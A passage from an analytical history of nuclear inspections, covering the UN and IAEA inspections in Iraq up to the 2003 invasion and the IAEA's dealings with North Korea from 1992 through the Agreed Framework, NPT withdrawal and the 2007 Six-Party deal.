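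Iraq rejected the resolution but lost little by doing so. The resolution removed the ceiling on Iraq's oil sales under the oil-for-food scheme whether or not inspectors returned. Smuggling and illicit trade were also growing, and by 2001 the sanctions "were in free fall", according to the American investigation reported by the Los Angeles Times (2004).

### Resolution 1441 and the return of the inspectors

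After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government became much less willing to tolerate uncertainty about Iraq. President George W. Bush demanded action at the UN in September 2002, and within days Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. The Council declared the breach without a new finding by the IAEA Board. Iraq had 30 days to submit a full declaration of its programmes and had to let inspectors go anywhere, including Saddam's palaces.

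Resolution 1441 threatened "serious consequences" if Iraq did not comply but offered no sanctions relief if it did. US Secretary of State Colin Powell later dismissed Resolution 1284 as a failed bargain that gave partial relief for partial disclosure.

Inspections resumed on 27 November. Iraq's declaration of 7 December ran to thousands of pages, but Blix saw no new evidence in it. Braut-Hegghammer found that officials had even removed information Iraq had declared in the 1990s. Much of the equipment and research had both civilian and military uses, and the officials feared that any mention of it would become a pretext for war.

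The inspectors got into buildings easily but had more difficulty reaching people and documents. The United Nations (2003) summary of the Council's meeting on 7 March records more than 550 UNMOVIC inspections at about 350 sites by the end of February, all without notice and nearly all with prompt access. The IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. Of the 38 people UNMOVIC had asked for private interviews, only ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. Blix therefore distinguished between cooperation on "process", which was good from the start, and cooperation on "substance", which improved only from late January.

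UNMOVIC did find some violations. In January its inspectors found empty chemical munitions, and in February Blix ordered Iraq to destroy its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which could fly further than the permitted 150 km. Iraq had broken up 34 of them by 7 March.

Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, his successor at the IAEA, both thought outside pressure might explain Iraq's better behaviour. They were probably right, since Iraq had kept the inspectors out for four years and let them in when an invasion looked likely. Blix told the Council that verifying disarmament would take months, even with full Iraqi cooperation.

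### The aluminium tubes and the Niger documents

The American case that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme relied heavily on two claims. Iraq had tried to buy large quantities of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. It had also reportedly agreed to buy uranium from Niger. ElBaradei addressed both on 7 March.

Iraq said the 81 mm-diameter tubes were for copying an artillery rocket. The IAEA examined design documents, purchase records, minutes of committee meetings and samples, and interviewed the people involved. It particularly wanted to know why Iraq had kept changing the tolerances, the permitted variation in the tubes' dimensions, because rockets do not normally need such precision. It found the reasons for the changes in the records. ElBaradei concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed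 the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

The uranium claim rested on documents that described a sale agreed between 1999 and 2001. The United States gave them to the IAEA in February 2003. The IAEA consulted outside experts and found that the documents were not authentic. Four days after ElBaradei's briefing, the internal CIA paper *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) stated that the CIA did not dispute this conclusion.

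ElBaradei also told the Council that industry had deteriorated at most of the sites and that many skilled staff had left. After three months of inspections, the IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme".

Powell answered that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from clearing Iraq when the secret programme was discovered. The warning was fair, but by 2003 the IAEA had studied the programme for twelve years, could enter any building and had tested the specific American claims against documents and physical samples. Powell still disputed its finding on the aluminium tubes, citing evidence from a European country about their tolerances.

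### A war over suspected violations

France, Russia and China wanted the inspections to continue, and France said it would block any resolution authorising force. The United States and Britain invaded without one on 20 March 2003. They overthrew Saddam within three weeks, and the years of violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The invasion may also have influenced Libya, which gave up its secret programme that December.

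Probably no inspection result could have prevented the war. Pauly (2025), in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of a book on coercion, collects evidence that Bush had decided by mid-2002 to remove Saddam. In March 2003 Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country while privately holding that American troops would go in even if he left. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argue that the main American motive was to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can act on a sincere suspicion and still commit itself before it has seen the evidence. The inspections mattered more to undecided governments, and they helped to deny the invaders the Security Council's approval.

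### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of about 1,200 people, to look for the weapons. Its head, Charles Duelfer, published the group's main report in autumn 2004, after 15 months of searching. The group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that its ability to rebuild one had "progressively decayed" since then. Iraq had also destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles in the early 1990s.

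The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to end the sanctions and keep the option of reviving his weapons programmes afterwards. He had tried to hold on to the scientists' expertise. According to Survey Group text quoted in emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009), he believed that such weapons had saved his regime several times, including in the war against Iran in the 1980s.

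The evidence of Saddam's intentions is much weaker than the evidence of what he possessed. Salon (2004) pointed out that the Iraq Survey Group found no concrete plan or direct order, and relied mainly on Saddam's cryptic remarks and his aides' interpretations of them. He may well have wanted the weapons back, but he had not rebuilt the nuclear programme during four years without inspectors, even as the sanctions weakened.

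Duelfer told the US Senate that he could not definitively answer some questions about leftover stocks, although he judged that there were none, RFE/RL reported. By then American forces had occupied Iraq for over a year and had its officials in custody. Inspectors working with the consent of an Iraqi government could not have met a stricter standard of proof.

### The cheater's dilemma

Saddam had disarmed and wanted the sanctions lifted, yet he did not tell the inspectors everything. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that he had no good way to do so. When a state that has cheated reveals more about its past, it gives other governments new reasons to distrust and punish it, but if it keeps denying, they do not believe it even when it is telling the truth. Iraq's leaders expected either course to prolong the sanctions.

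Iraq had created this problem for itself. In 1991 its weapons scientists recommended full disclosure because they thought the programmes were too large to hide. Hussein Kamel overruled them and chose to declare only what outsiders already knew. When inspectors uncovered the deception, the CIA concluded that Iraq was hiding things mainly to preserve future options, rather than because it feared exposing its past. Braut-Hegghammer considers this judgment sensible for October 1991, but the CIA never seriously reconsidered it as Iraq's behaviour changed.

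In 1995, when UNSCOM had strong evidence of a biological weapons programme, Iraq's leaders disagreed over how to respond. Tariq Aziz wanted to admit the programme and close the matter. Kamel warned that an admission would show Iraq's earlier declarations to be false and reopen every file. As a compromise, Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons, which nobody was likely to believe. After Kamel defected that August, Iraq released far more, and sceptical governments took the new material as proof that it was always hiding something.

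Saddam also had trouble getting his own officials to obey. In early 2003 the head of Iraq's monitoring directorate spent hours pleading with staff to cooperate, and some still refused. Others had hidden documents, including centrifuge designs, in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. Attempts to avoid trouble could look like concealment. Officials told their staff never to mention nerve gas in communications, and in February 2003 Powell presented one such intercepted order to the Council as evidence of a cover-up.

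Pauly accepts much of this but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. He sees a larger obstacle in the United States' failure to convince Iraq that compliance would end its punishment. He concedes that his own theory cannot explain why Saddam readmitted inspectors in 2002, when Iraq had even less reason to expect relief. The threat of invasion is the obvious explanation. One of Saddam's senior advisers said publicly in early 2003 that war was coming anyway and that Iraq was trying not to strengthen the case for it.

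### Was Iraq bluffing to deter Iran?

A rival explanation is that Saddam deliberately left doubt about whether Iraq still had banned weapons, to deter Iran from attacking. UN inspectors suggested something like this to Washington and London as early as 1992, and it became popular after the invasion. The best evidence for it is Saddam's statement to an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about American reprisals for keeping the inspectors out.

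That statement may help explain why he kept the inspectors out after 1998, but it does not show that he pretended to have weapons. He also made it in captivity, when he had reason to present his decisions as strategy. The Survey Group believed he wanted to revive his programmes to counter Iran, but that is a claim about his future plans, not about a bluff.

Iraq's internal records do not fit well with the idea that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. Iraq consistently denied having the weapons, and at a private meeting in 1998 Saddam told his colleagues, "We have nothing; not even one screw." In early 2002 officials considered publishing Iraq's old declarations in newspapers to rebut the American and British allegations. Their long list of objections included treaty obligations, the need to protect former suppliers and the secrecy of missile data. Braut-Hegghammer found that military security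 was a minor concern, raised only about missiles. A government trying to frighten Iran is unlikely to have considered publishing the declarations. Pauly, who also studied the records, found no new evidence for the bluff. Fear of Iran may have made Saddam more reluctant to let inspectors in, but the cheater's dilemma explains far more of what Iraq did once they were there.

### No agreed test and no credible promise

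Iraq never had a settled list of what it had to do to close its disarmament file. Resolution 1284 called in 1999 for tasks that were "clearly defined and precise", but at the end of February 2003 UNMOVIC was still finishing an internal list of unresolved issues. Blix presented the draft work programme to the Council on 19 March, after his inspectors had left Iraq and one day before the invasion.

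Britain had circulated its own list of six tests a week earlier. One required Saddam to admit on television that Iraq had hidden banned weapons and promise to surrender any that remained. A country with none left would have struggled to satisfy anyone who believed it was still hiding them.

To set a usable test, the Security Council would have had to decide how much uncertainty it would accept. Iraq had secretly destroyed chemical and biological weapons in 1991, and nobody could reconstruct the exact quantities. Much less uncertainty remained about the nuclear program, and ElBaradei proposed to address it through long-term monitoring, in which inspectors would look for new activity without first requiring a complete account of past activity. This would have suited Iraq, whose factories were decaying, provided that the inspectors could stay.

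Resolving the dispute would also have required a promise that Iraq could believe. Saddam told his advisers that the choice was between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them. By 2002 he also faced the prospect of war, which led Iraq to give inspectors nearly four months of access. But Resolution 1441 contained no assurance that full compliance would end either the sanctions or the threat of war. The Council lifted most of the sanctions in May 2003, after Saddam had fallen, without ruling on whether Iraq had disarmed. It closed UNMOVIC in 2007 and removed the last special restrictions on Iraq's civilian nuclear work in 2010.

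## North Korea, 1992–2002: a refused inspection and a negotiated freeze

While one group of IAEA inspectors was still demolishing Iraqi plants, another began work in North Korea. This group had only an ordinary safeguards agreement, without the ceasefire resolution and embargo that backed the inspections in Iraq. Within about two months it found signs that North Korea's declaration was false, but North Korea never let it take samples at two sites that might have settled the matter. A deal with the United States eventually stopped North Korea's plutonium production but put off the question of past production for years.

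### The mismatched samples

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union would not supply power reactors otherwise. It should have had a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997), part of a history published by the agency, notes that the agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late. By then North Korea had for six years been running an uninspected reactor at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 km north of Pyongyang.

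The reactor was of a type Britain had used to make plutonium for its first bombs. Plutonium forms in the uranium fuel while a reactor runs, but a bomb-maker must separate it chemically from the used fuel, a process called reprocessing. On 4 May 1992 North Korea declared this small reactor, which could generate 5 megawatts of electricity, and two unfinished ones of 50 and 200 megawatts. It also declared a nearly complete "Radiochemical Laboratory", which was in fact a reprocessing plant.

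North Korea said it had separated plutonium in this plant only once, in the spring of 1990. The plutonium came from damaged fuel rods removed during a reactor shutdown of about 100 days in 1989, according to the physicians' group IPPNW (2023). North Korea declared 62 grams, from 86 broken rods (Lewis, *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*), while a bomb needs several kilograms.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle plutonium. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, describes three conflicts with the declaration:

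- **Dates.** Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a sample indicates when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.
- **Origin.** Plutonium and waste from the same rods should contain the same mix of plutonium isotopes. The waste and the glove boxes had a different share of plutonium-240 from the declared plutonium, which implied that North Korea had processed other rods too.
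- **Irradiation.** The isotopes also showed that the fuel had undergone more irradiation than North Korea claimed, and so had contained more plutonium.

In a briefing to the Security Council that the IAEA (1993) published, Blix, who still headed the agency, compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to two gloves that did not match. There had to be undeclared waste that matched the plutonium, and undeclared plutonium that matched the waste.

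The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. The amount was a few tens of grams at most if North Korea had secretly reprocessed fuel from an older Soviet-supplied research reactor, but several kilograms if it had taken many more rods from the 5-megawatt reactor. North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies, but it could not explain the glove-box measurements.

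There was strong evidence that North Korea's declaration was false, but much weaker evidence that it had enough plutonium for a bomb. Albright put the possible total at 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, and warned that such estimates might be high because no analyst wanted to guess too low.

### The two waste sites

A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist. Blix told the Council that separating each kilogram also leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is far harder to hide and can be analysed by inspectors to work out how much plutonium was separated. In the autumn of 1992 the United States gave the IAEA satellite pictures of what looked like two undeclared waste stores at Yongbyon.

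One was an outdoor site with a pattern of round and square holes in concrete, similar to a waste site at Tuwaitha in Iraq. In later pictures, earth covered the holes, the road was gone and someone had planted trees. The other was a 50-metre-long building near the reprocessing plant. Early pictures showed two storeys, but the builders later piled earth around the lower one to make it a basement. Two trenches, possibly for pipes, had connected the building to the plant.

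IAEA officials had visited this building in September, before they saw the pictures. Their hosts called it a one-storey building, and the officials saw only military equipment inside. Blix now wanted to send people back to take samples. He first asked for an informal visit under North Korea's standing invitation to see any site in the country, because he thought this would be less dramatic than a special inspection. North Korea refused. It said both sites were military and objected to the IAEA's use of another country's intelligence. The IAEA answered that its own samples had raised the doubts, and that a military site was not exempt if the agency had reason to think nuclear waste was there.

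On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites. It remains the only special inspection the IAEA has demanded against a state's will. Two weeks later he showed the satellite pictures to the Board in a closed session. According to Findlay, this was the first time the Board had seen American intelligence. North Korea's ambassador called the pictures fake. Brazil, China, India and Russia had been reluctant to order an inspection, but on 25 February the Board declared access "essential and urgent" without a vote. It told Blix to report back within a month.

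The pictures alone would have persuaded fewer governments. The IAEA collected the samples on its own visits to plants that, as the Office of Technology Assessment observed, American officials would almost certainly never have been allowed to enter. The samples gave the Board a reason to believe the pictures without having to trust Washington.

### A finding without a penalty

North Korea responded on 12 March by announcing that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. It complained of American nuclear threats and accused the IAEA of taking sides. The United States and South Korea were then holding Team Spirit, a large annual military exercise, and North Korea had declared a "state of semi-war". Blix replied that the safeguards agreement still applied during the notice period, but North Korea refused to admit his inspectors.

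On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2. China and Libya voted against, and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) shows that the finding rested on North Korea's refusal to provide access and information. The Board also found, under paragraph 19, that the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material to weapons.

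The Security Council took more than a month to agree on Resolution 825, which it adopted on 11 May by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. China would not accept a demand, so the Council "called upon" North Korea to comply. The resolution set no deadline and imposed no penalty. It encouraged other states to help find a solution, and in June the United States opened direct talks with North Korea.

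On 11 June, one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it in return for American assurances against the threat and use of force. This was its first concession since the finding, but North Korea still refused the special inspection, and for the next year it limited inspectors mainly to servicing seals and cameras. By December 1993 Blix was telling the Board that such visits no longer gave meaningful assurance even about the declared plants.

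North Korea claimed that suspending its withdrawal from the NPT had given it a "unique status", with fewer duties than other members. To support this claim, it quoted a message from Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, in a document that the UN Security Council (1994) circulated, presenting the message as proof that Washington had accepted limited inspections. North Korea owed the IAEA full inspections whatever it had agreed with Washington, but it could now play American and IAEA officials off against each other.

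### Unloading the reactor

In April 1994 North Korea shut down the 5-megawatt reactor to replace its fuel. The core held about 8,000 fuel rods, and North Korea said that nearly all of them had been there since the reactor started in 1986. If so, North Korea could not have removed many in 1989 or have much undeclared plutonium.

The IAEA could test this claim by measuring how heavily the rods had been irradiated, because a rod loaded in 1989 would have spent about three fewer years in the reactor than one loaded in 1986. But rods near the centre of a core receive more neutrons than rods near the edge, so a lightly irradiated rod might be a replacement or might have spent eight years at the edge. Inspectors therefore needed to choose a few hundred rods from known positions and set them aside for measurement.

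North Korea began unloading the rods before the IAEA had agreed to the procedure, and told the agency on 12 May that it had started. It let inspectors watch the rest of the work but not select rods. It had said the job would take two months, but by using a new machine and working around the clock, it removed almost half the fuel by 27 May. It offered to let inspectors sample the rods later in the storage pond, but by then nobody would know where in the core each rod had been. The UN Security Council expressed grave concern on 30 May, and three days later the IAEA announced that it had lost the chance to select the rods it needed.

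North Korea denied that it had destroyed the evidence. Its UN ambassador, Pak (1994), sent the Council a letter in which the country's atomic energy department accused Blix of a "hasty conclusion". But the IAEA had told North Korea exactly which records it needed, and North Korea had removed the fuel too fast for anyone to make them. It is hard to see why it would have done so if the measurements would have supported its account.

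Inspectors stayed at the pond, so they could still detect any attempt to remove the fuel. Albright estimated that the rods contained 25 kg of plutonium, give or take 8 kg, enough for four or five weapons. The unloading had deprived the IAEA of its best evidence about past plutonium production, but the much larger quantity in the rods remained under its cameras.

### Sanctions drafts, strike plans and Carter's visit

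The United States broke off talks on 3 June and began drafting Security Council sanctions. China and Japan had objections, so American officials switched to a plan for gradual penalties. On 10 June the IAEA Board suspended all non-medical aid to North Korea, worth about $250,000 a year. North Korea left the agency three days later. On 16 June the United States proposed a series of increasingly severe sanctions, although a vote was still weeks away. North Korea repeated an earlier warning that sanctions would mean war.

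William Perry, the US defence secretary, later wrote that the Pentagon had drawn up plans to bomb Yongbyon. He believed the attack would succeed but could start a war in which North Korea would devastate South Korea. Bombing also would not have destroyed any plutonium North Korea had already separated and hidden. President Bill Clinton was discussing reinforcements with his advisers when former President Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang.

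Carter had gone there as a private citizen to meet Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader. Kim agreed not to refuel the reactor or reprocess the used fuel while talks continued, and to let the inspectors stay. Clinton announced the freeze on 22 June and suspended his push for sanctions. Kim died on 8 July, but the negotiations resumed in August, and the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October.

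When North Korea accepted the freeze, it faced possible sanctions and war, and it was also being offered better relations and new reactors. The threats probably affected the timing, but they do not explain the main terms, because North Korea had proposed exchanging its reactors for a different type in July 1993, almost a year before the crisis peaked. The non-compliance finding, Resolution 825 and the loss of IAEA aid had not persuaded North Korea to concede anything on the two waste sites, and it had responded to the loss of aid by leaving the agency.

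### The Agreed Framework, term by term

The United States promised to arrange for North Korea to receive two light-water reactors with a combined output of about 2,000 megawatts. These are harder to use for weapons than the reactors North Korea was building. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), would build them for about $4 billion, with South Korea paying over half. In return, North Korea would freeze its own reactors and eventually dismantle them.

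| Term | What the two sides agreed | What had happened by December 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | North Korea would stop work at its three reactors, fuel plant and reprocessing plant | It kept all five shut until that month |
| Monitoring | IAEA inspectors would verify the freeze | They had stayed at Yongbyon continuously |
| Used fuel | North Korea would store the rods safely and not reprocess them | The rods were in sealed cans, still at Yongbyon |
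| Fuel oil | The United States would arrange 500,000 tonnes a year until the first new reactor was ready | Shipments had often been late, and KEDO had just suspended them |
| New reactors | KEDO would build two, with a target date of 2003 | Builders had poured the first concrete in August 2002 |
| Past plutonium | North Korea would accept all necessary inspections before receiving key nuclear parts | Inspectors had still not taken samples at the waste sites |
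| Dismantlement | North Korea would finish it when the new reactors were complete | It was not yet due |
| Relations | Both sides would ease trade limits and move towards diplomatic ties | Washington had eased some sanctions, but there were no embassies |

The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not use, or threaten to use, nuclear weapons against North Korea. North Korea agreed to remain in the NPT and to take steps to carry out an earlier agreement with South Korea that neither would have enrichment or reprocessing plants.

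The order of the steps was meant to make up for the lack of trust. North Korea would not get the parts needed to make the new reactors work until it had accounted for its plutonium, and it would keep its old plants until the new ones were finished. This order also let either side restart the crisis if the other fell behind. Clinton tried to make the American promise more credible with a personal letter, *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), which pledged "the full powers of my office" to get the reactors built. But the framework was an executive agreement, not a treaty, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* pointed out that carrying it out depended heavily on Congress.

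Under the framework, North Korea gave up reprocessing, which its safeguards agreement allowed if declared, but it won years of delay for inspections it was already obliged to accept. Fischer explains that the United States could tolerate uncertainty about past plutonium production but not continued production, even under inspection. Mohamed ElBaradei, then a senior IAEA official, disliked the arrangement because it left North Korea automatically in non-compliance while the agency did nothing.

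### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

North Korea made no plutonium at Yongbyon for about eight years, and inspectors were there to confirm it. The small reactor could have made enough for roughly one weapon a year, so the freeze prevented about eight weapons' worth from that reactor alone.

The unfinished reactors could have made far more plutonium. Fischer reports that the 50-megawatt reactor was due for completion in 1995 and could have produced 40 to 50 kg a year, enough for five to ten warheads. Seven years of operation at that rate would have yielded 280 to 350 kg. The CIA told Congress in November 2002 that the two larger reactors together could make about 275 kg a year once complete. These are upper limits, since North Korea might have built the reactors late or run them badly. It never completed either reactor, even after the freeze ended, so this part of the freeze's benefit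 outlasted the agreement.

The IAEA made no comparable progress on past production. It held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea, but its *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records no progress on the key issues. In September 2000 the agency estimated it would need three to four years to check the original declaration. KEDO planned to deliver the first key nuclear parts in mid-2005, so the check had to start by mid-2002. North Korea would not even discuss a programme of work. The reactor project was running years late by then, which gave North Korea an excuse to wait.

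### The secret enrichment effort

In the mid- or late 1990s, North Korea also began working on uranium enrichment, which could supply material for a bomb without plutonium. According to the Wikipedia article *Agreed Framework*, Joel Wit, who coordinated the American side of the framework until 2000, said that his government had known of this cheating since 1998. Inspectors at Yongbyon could not have found it. They had access to the five frozen plants, and centrifuges can run in an ordinary-looking building almost anywhere.

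In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. North Korea denied that they had. Harrison's *Did North Korea Cheat?* questioned whether the American evidence supported the accusation. His doubts about how far the work had advanced were reasonable, because outsiders could not establish this at the time. But the suspicion that North Korea wanted an enrichment plant was sound, since it showed a working one to visiting American scientists in 2010.

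The framework's freeze did not mention enrichment. But a secret enrichment programme conflicted with North Korea's promise to implement its agreement with South Korea, and any undeclared enrichment of nuclear material would have broken its safeguards agreement.

### Was it a good bargain?

American critics complained that North Korea was being rewarded for stopping something it should never have started, and that other states would copy it. They also said that the new reactors would increase its ability to make weapons. Albright and Higgins (2000) rejected the claim about weapons in *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle* (text published by the Nautilus Institute). They accepted that the two light-water reactors would discharge about 500 kg of plutonium a year. But North Korea would have to separate it from highly radioactive fuel, which is harder than with fuel from its own reactors, and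 its only known reprocessing plant was shut and under IAEA monitoring. The critics had also left out the plutonium from the largest of the reactors that North Korea was giving up. Light-water reactors also need enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to import.

The objection that the deal rewarded a violation is stronger, but it is decisive only if a better option existed. China opposed sanctions, and bombing risked a war that could have killed huge numbers of people. Fischer observed that the critics offered no credible alternative. The deal held back dozens of potential weapons in exchange for oil and a reactor site that was never finished, which looks better than sanctions or bombing.

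The critics had a stronger case about what North Korea was allowed to keep. It still had the reprocessing plant, the staff and 8,000 rods of used fuel, all usable or close to it. The framework provided for the fuel's removal, but only once the new reactors were well advanced. The United States would probably have had to offer more in 1994 to get the fuel removed earlier, but North Korea would then have had much less to restart.

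Supporters of the framework had argued in 1994 that North Korea would comply because any cheating would cancel its benefits. But when KEDO stopped the oil in 2002 because of enrichment, North Korea responded by ending the freeze on plutonium. Harrison and other defenders of the framework thought that the United States should have protected the plutonium freeze while it investigated the enrichment claim. The Bush administration did not want to keep supplying a government that it believed had cheated. In late December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors out, with the used fuel still in the pond.

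## North Korea, 2002–2026: withdrawal, nuclear tests and late sanctions

The last IAEA inspectors left North Korea on 31 December 2002, and ten days later the country announced that it was leaving the NPT. The Security Council imposed no penalty until 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then a nuclear bomb. The Council's sanctions eventually became severe, but they did not stop the weapons programme. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon only once, from 2007 to 2009, after North Korea agreed to shut the site down in exchange for fuel oil and the return of frozen bank deposits.

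### Breaking the seals

When the United States accused North Korea of secret enrichment in October 2002, the IAEA wrote to Pyongyang twice to ask whether the report was accurate, but got no answer. In November KEDO suspended the fuel oil deliveries. The Board then demanded a reply about enrichment, and North Korea's foreign minister rejected the demand and blamed American hostility.

On 12 December North Korea said it would restart its frozen plants and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. ElBaradei, who by then headed the agency, proposed an orderly change from monitoring the freeze to ordinary safeguards, under which the plants could run while inspectors watched. North Korea replied that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records that North Korean staff cut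 most of the seals at the 5-megawatt reactor on 21 December, and all those at the pond holding the 8,000 used fuel rods the next day. It also records that by 24 December they had done the same at the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant, where a small amount of separated plutonium had been under seal.

Detection was almost immediate because inspectors were on site and told Vienna the same day, but they could only report. Once the cameras were off, the IAEA lost its continuity of knowledge, so inspectors would have had to measure the material again even if they had returned promptly.

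North Korea said it needed the electricity from its 5-megawatt reactor, but the reactor could have replaced only a tiny part of the energy in 500,000 tonnes of oil a year. The spent fuel rods in the pond held enough plutonium for several bombs.

### Leaving the treaty

On 6 January 2003 the Board warned North Korea that it would be in "further non-compliance" unless it let the inspectors do their work. North Korea called the resolution unjust and announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January.

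Article X of the NPT lets a member leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member needs no permission, but must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. North Korea claimed it needed only one more day, because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal on the last day of the notice period. Du Preez and Potter (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, reported the more common view that the three months had to start again and would end on 10 April. NPT members have never formally settled the question.

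The date mattered because North Korea's safeguards agreement would lapse once it left the NPT. On 12 February, well within the three months, the Board declared that the agreement was still in force and found North Korea in further non-compliance. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General on the Implementation of the NPT Safeguards* (2003) shows that the Board reported to the Council both the non-compliance and its inability to rule out diversion. The vote was 31 to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining and two members absent.

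The resolution passed by a large majority partly because it threatened so little. *North Korea Nuclear Issue Sent to U.N. Security Council* (Aita, 2003) quotes ElBaradei as saying after the vote that nobody intended "to jump to sanctions right now". Russia still thought the referral was premature and said it would have voted in favour if the United States had opened direct talks with North Korea.

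North Korea thus became the first state to leave the NPT, and it left to escape an agreement it had been violating for a decade. Goldschmidt proposes a binding Council resolution under which any withdrawal notice that follows a non-compliance finding would count as a threat to international peace. The state would also have to surrender all the material and equipment it had received under its safeguards agreement.

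Such a rule would have spared the Council an argument in 2003 about whether it should be involved. But it would have recovered little from North Korea, because the country had built its own plutonium reactor and mined its own uranium, and other states would still have had to enforce it. The Council has not gone that far, but in Resolution 1887, of 2009, it promised to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving.

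### Forty-four months without sanctions

On 19 February the Council passed the Board's report to a group of experts. Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis as Pyongyang Vows To Avoid* (2003) quotes a diplomat as saying that the Council would pass on the ball "because we've never seen a ball like this before". The Council formally discussed North Korea on 9 April, the day before the withdrawal took effect under the usual reading of the NPT. China blocked the condemnation that the United States wanted, and the Council's president told reporters only that members were concerned. In July China and Russia blocked another American draft, according to VOA News' *China, Russia Block UN Anti-North Korea Statement* (2003).

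RFE/RL reported that China feared strong action would escalate the crisis and wanted the United States to talk to North Korea directly. North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. The Security Council was also bitterly divided over Iraq, which American and British forces had invaded three weeks earlier. Du Preez and Potter add that Pakistan, then a Council member, was unlikely to support criticism of North Korea because the two countries had reportedly cooperated on missiles and enrichment.

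The United States did not push very hard either. American diplomats had helped put the case on the Council's agenda, but they did not ask for sanctions, and the American ambassador called the April outcome "acceptable", according to the Southeast Missourian's *Security Council refuses to condemn North Korea*. China and Russia would probably have vetoed sanctions, but nobody forced them to use their vetoes.

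In August 2003 China began hosting the Six-Party Talks with the two Koreas, the United States, Russia and Japan. Governments that preferred diplomacy could now argue that sanctions would wreck the negotiations. North Korea restarted the reactor and said that it had reprocessed all 8,000 rods. American visitors found the storage pond empty in January 2004. In February 2005 North Korea declared that it had nuclear weapons.

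The Council finally acted after North Korea fired seven missiles in July 2006. Resolution 1695, adopted unanimously on 15 July, required states to stop trading missile technology with North Korea, though China insisted on leaving out any reference to Chapter VII. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII, demanding that North Korea return to the NPT and to IAEA safeguards.

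The Security Council adopted Resolution 1718 on 14 October 2006, 44 months and two days after the referral of 12 February 2003 and more than thirteen years after the Board's first finding, in April 1993. Nothing in the Board's report had become more serious that autumn, but North Korea had carried out a nuclear test that nobody could dispute or put down to poor bookkeeping, and had ignored a public warning from China not to test.

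### Frozen bank accounts and a second shutdown

The Six-Party Talks produced an agreement in principle on 19 September 2005, a year before the test. North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes and to return "at an early date" to the NPT and safeguards. The other parties offered energy aid and better relations, and the United States said it had no intention of attacking.

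Four days earlier, the US Treasury had accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, and the Macau authorities froze about $25 million in accounts linked to North Korea. The sum was small even for North Korea, but banks elsewhere began to refuse its business because they feared losing access to the American financial system. North Korea boycotted the talks from November 2005 and demanded its money back.

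The freeze clearly hurt North Korea, but for over a year it produced no nuclear concession. North Korea tested missiles and its first bomb while the money was still frozen. At the end of October 2006, soon after Resolution 1718, it agreed to return to the talks, and pressure from China may have contributed. The Bush administration also changed course by negotiating with North Korea directly and offering to resolve the bank dispute.

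On 13 February 2007 the six governments agreed on a sequence of exchanges:

1. North Korea would shut and seal the Yongbyon plants and readmit the IAEA, in return for 50,000 tonnes of fuel oil.
2. It would then declare all its nuclear programmes and disable the plants, in return for aid worth another 950,000 tonnes.
3. The United States would begin removing North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism and would ease trade restrictions.

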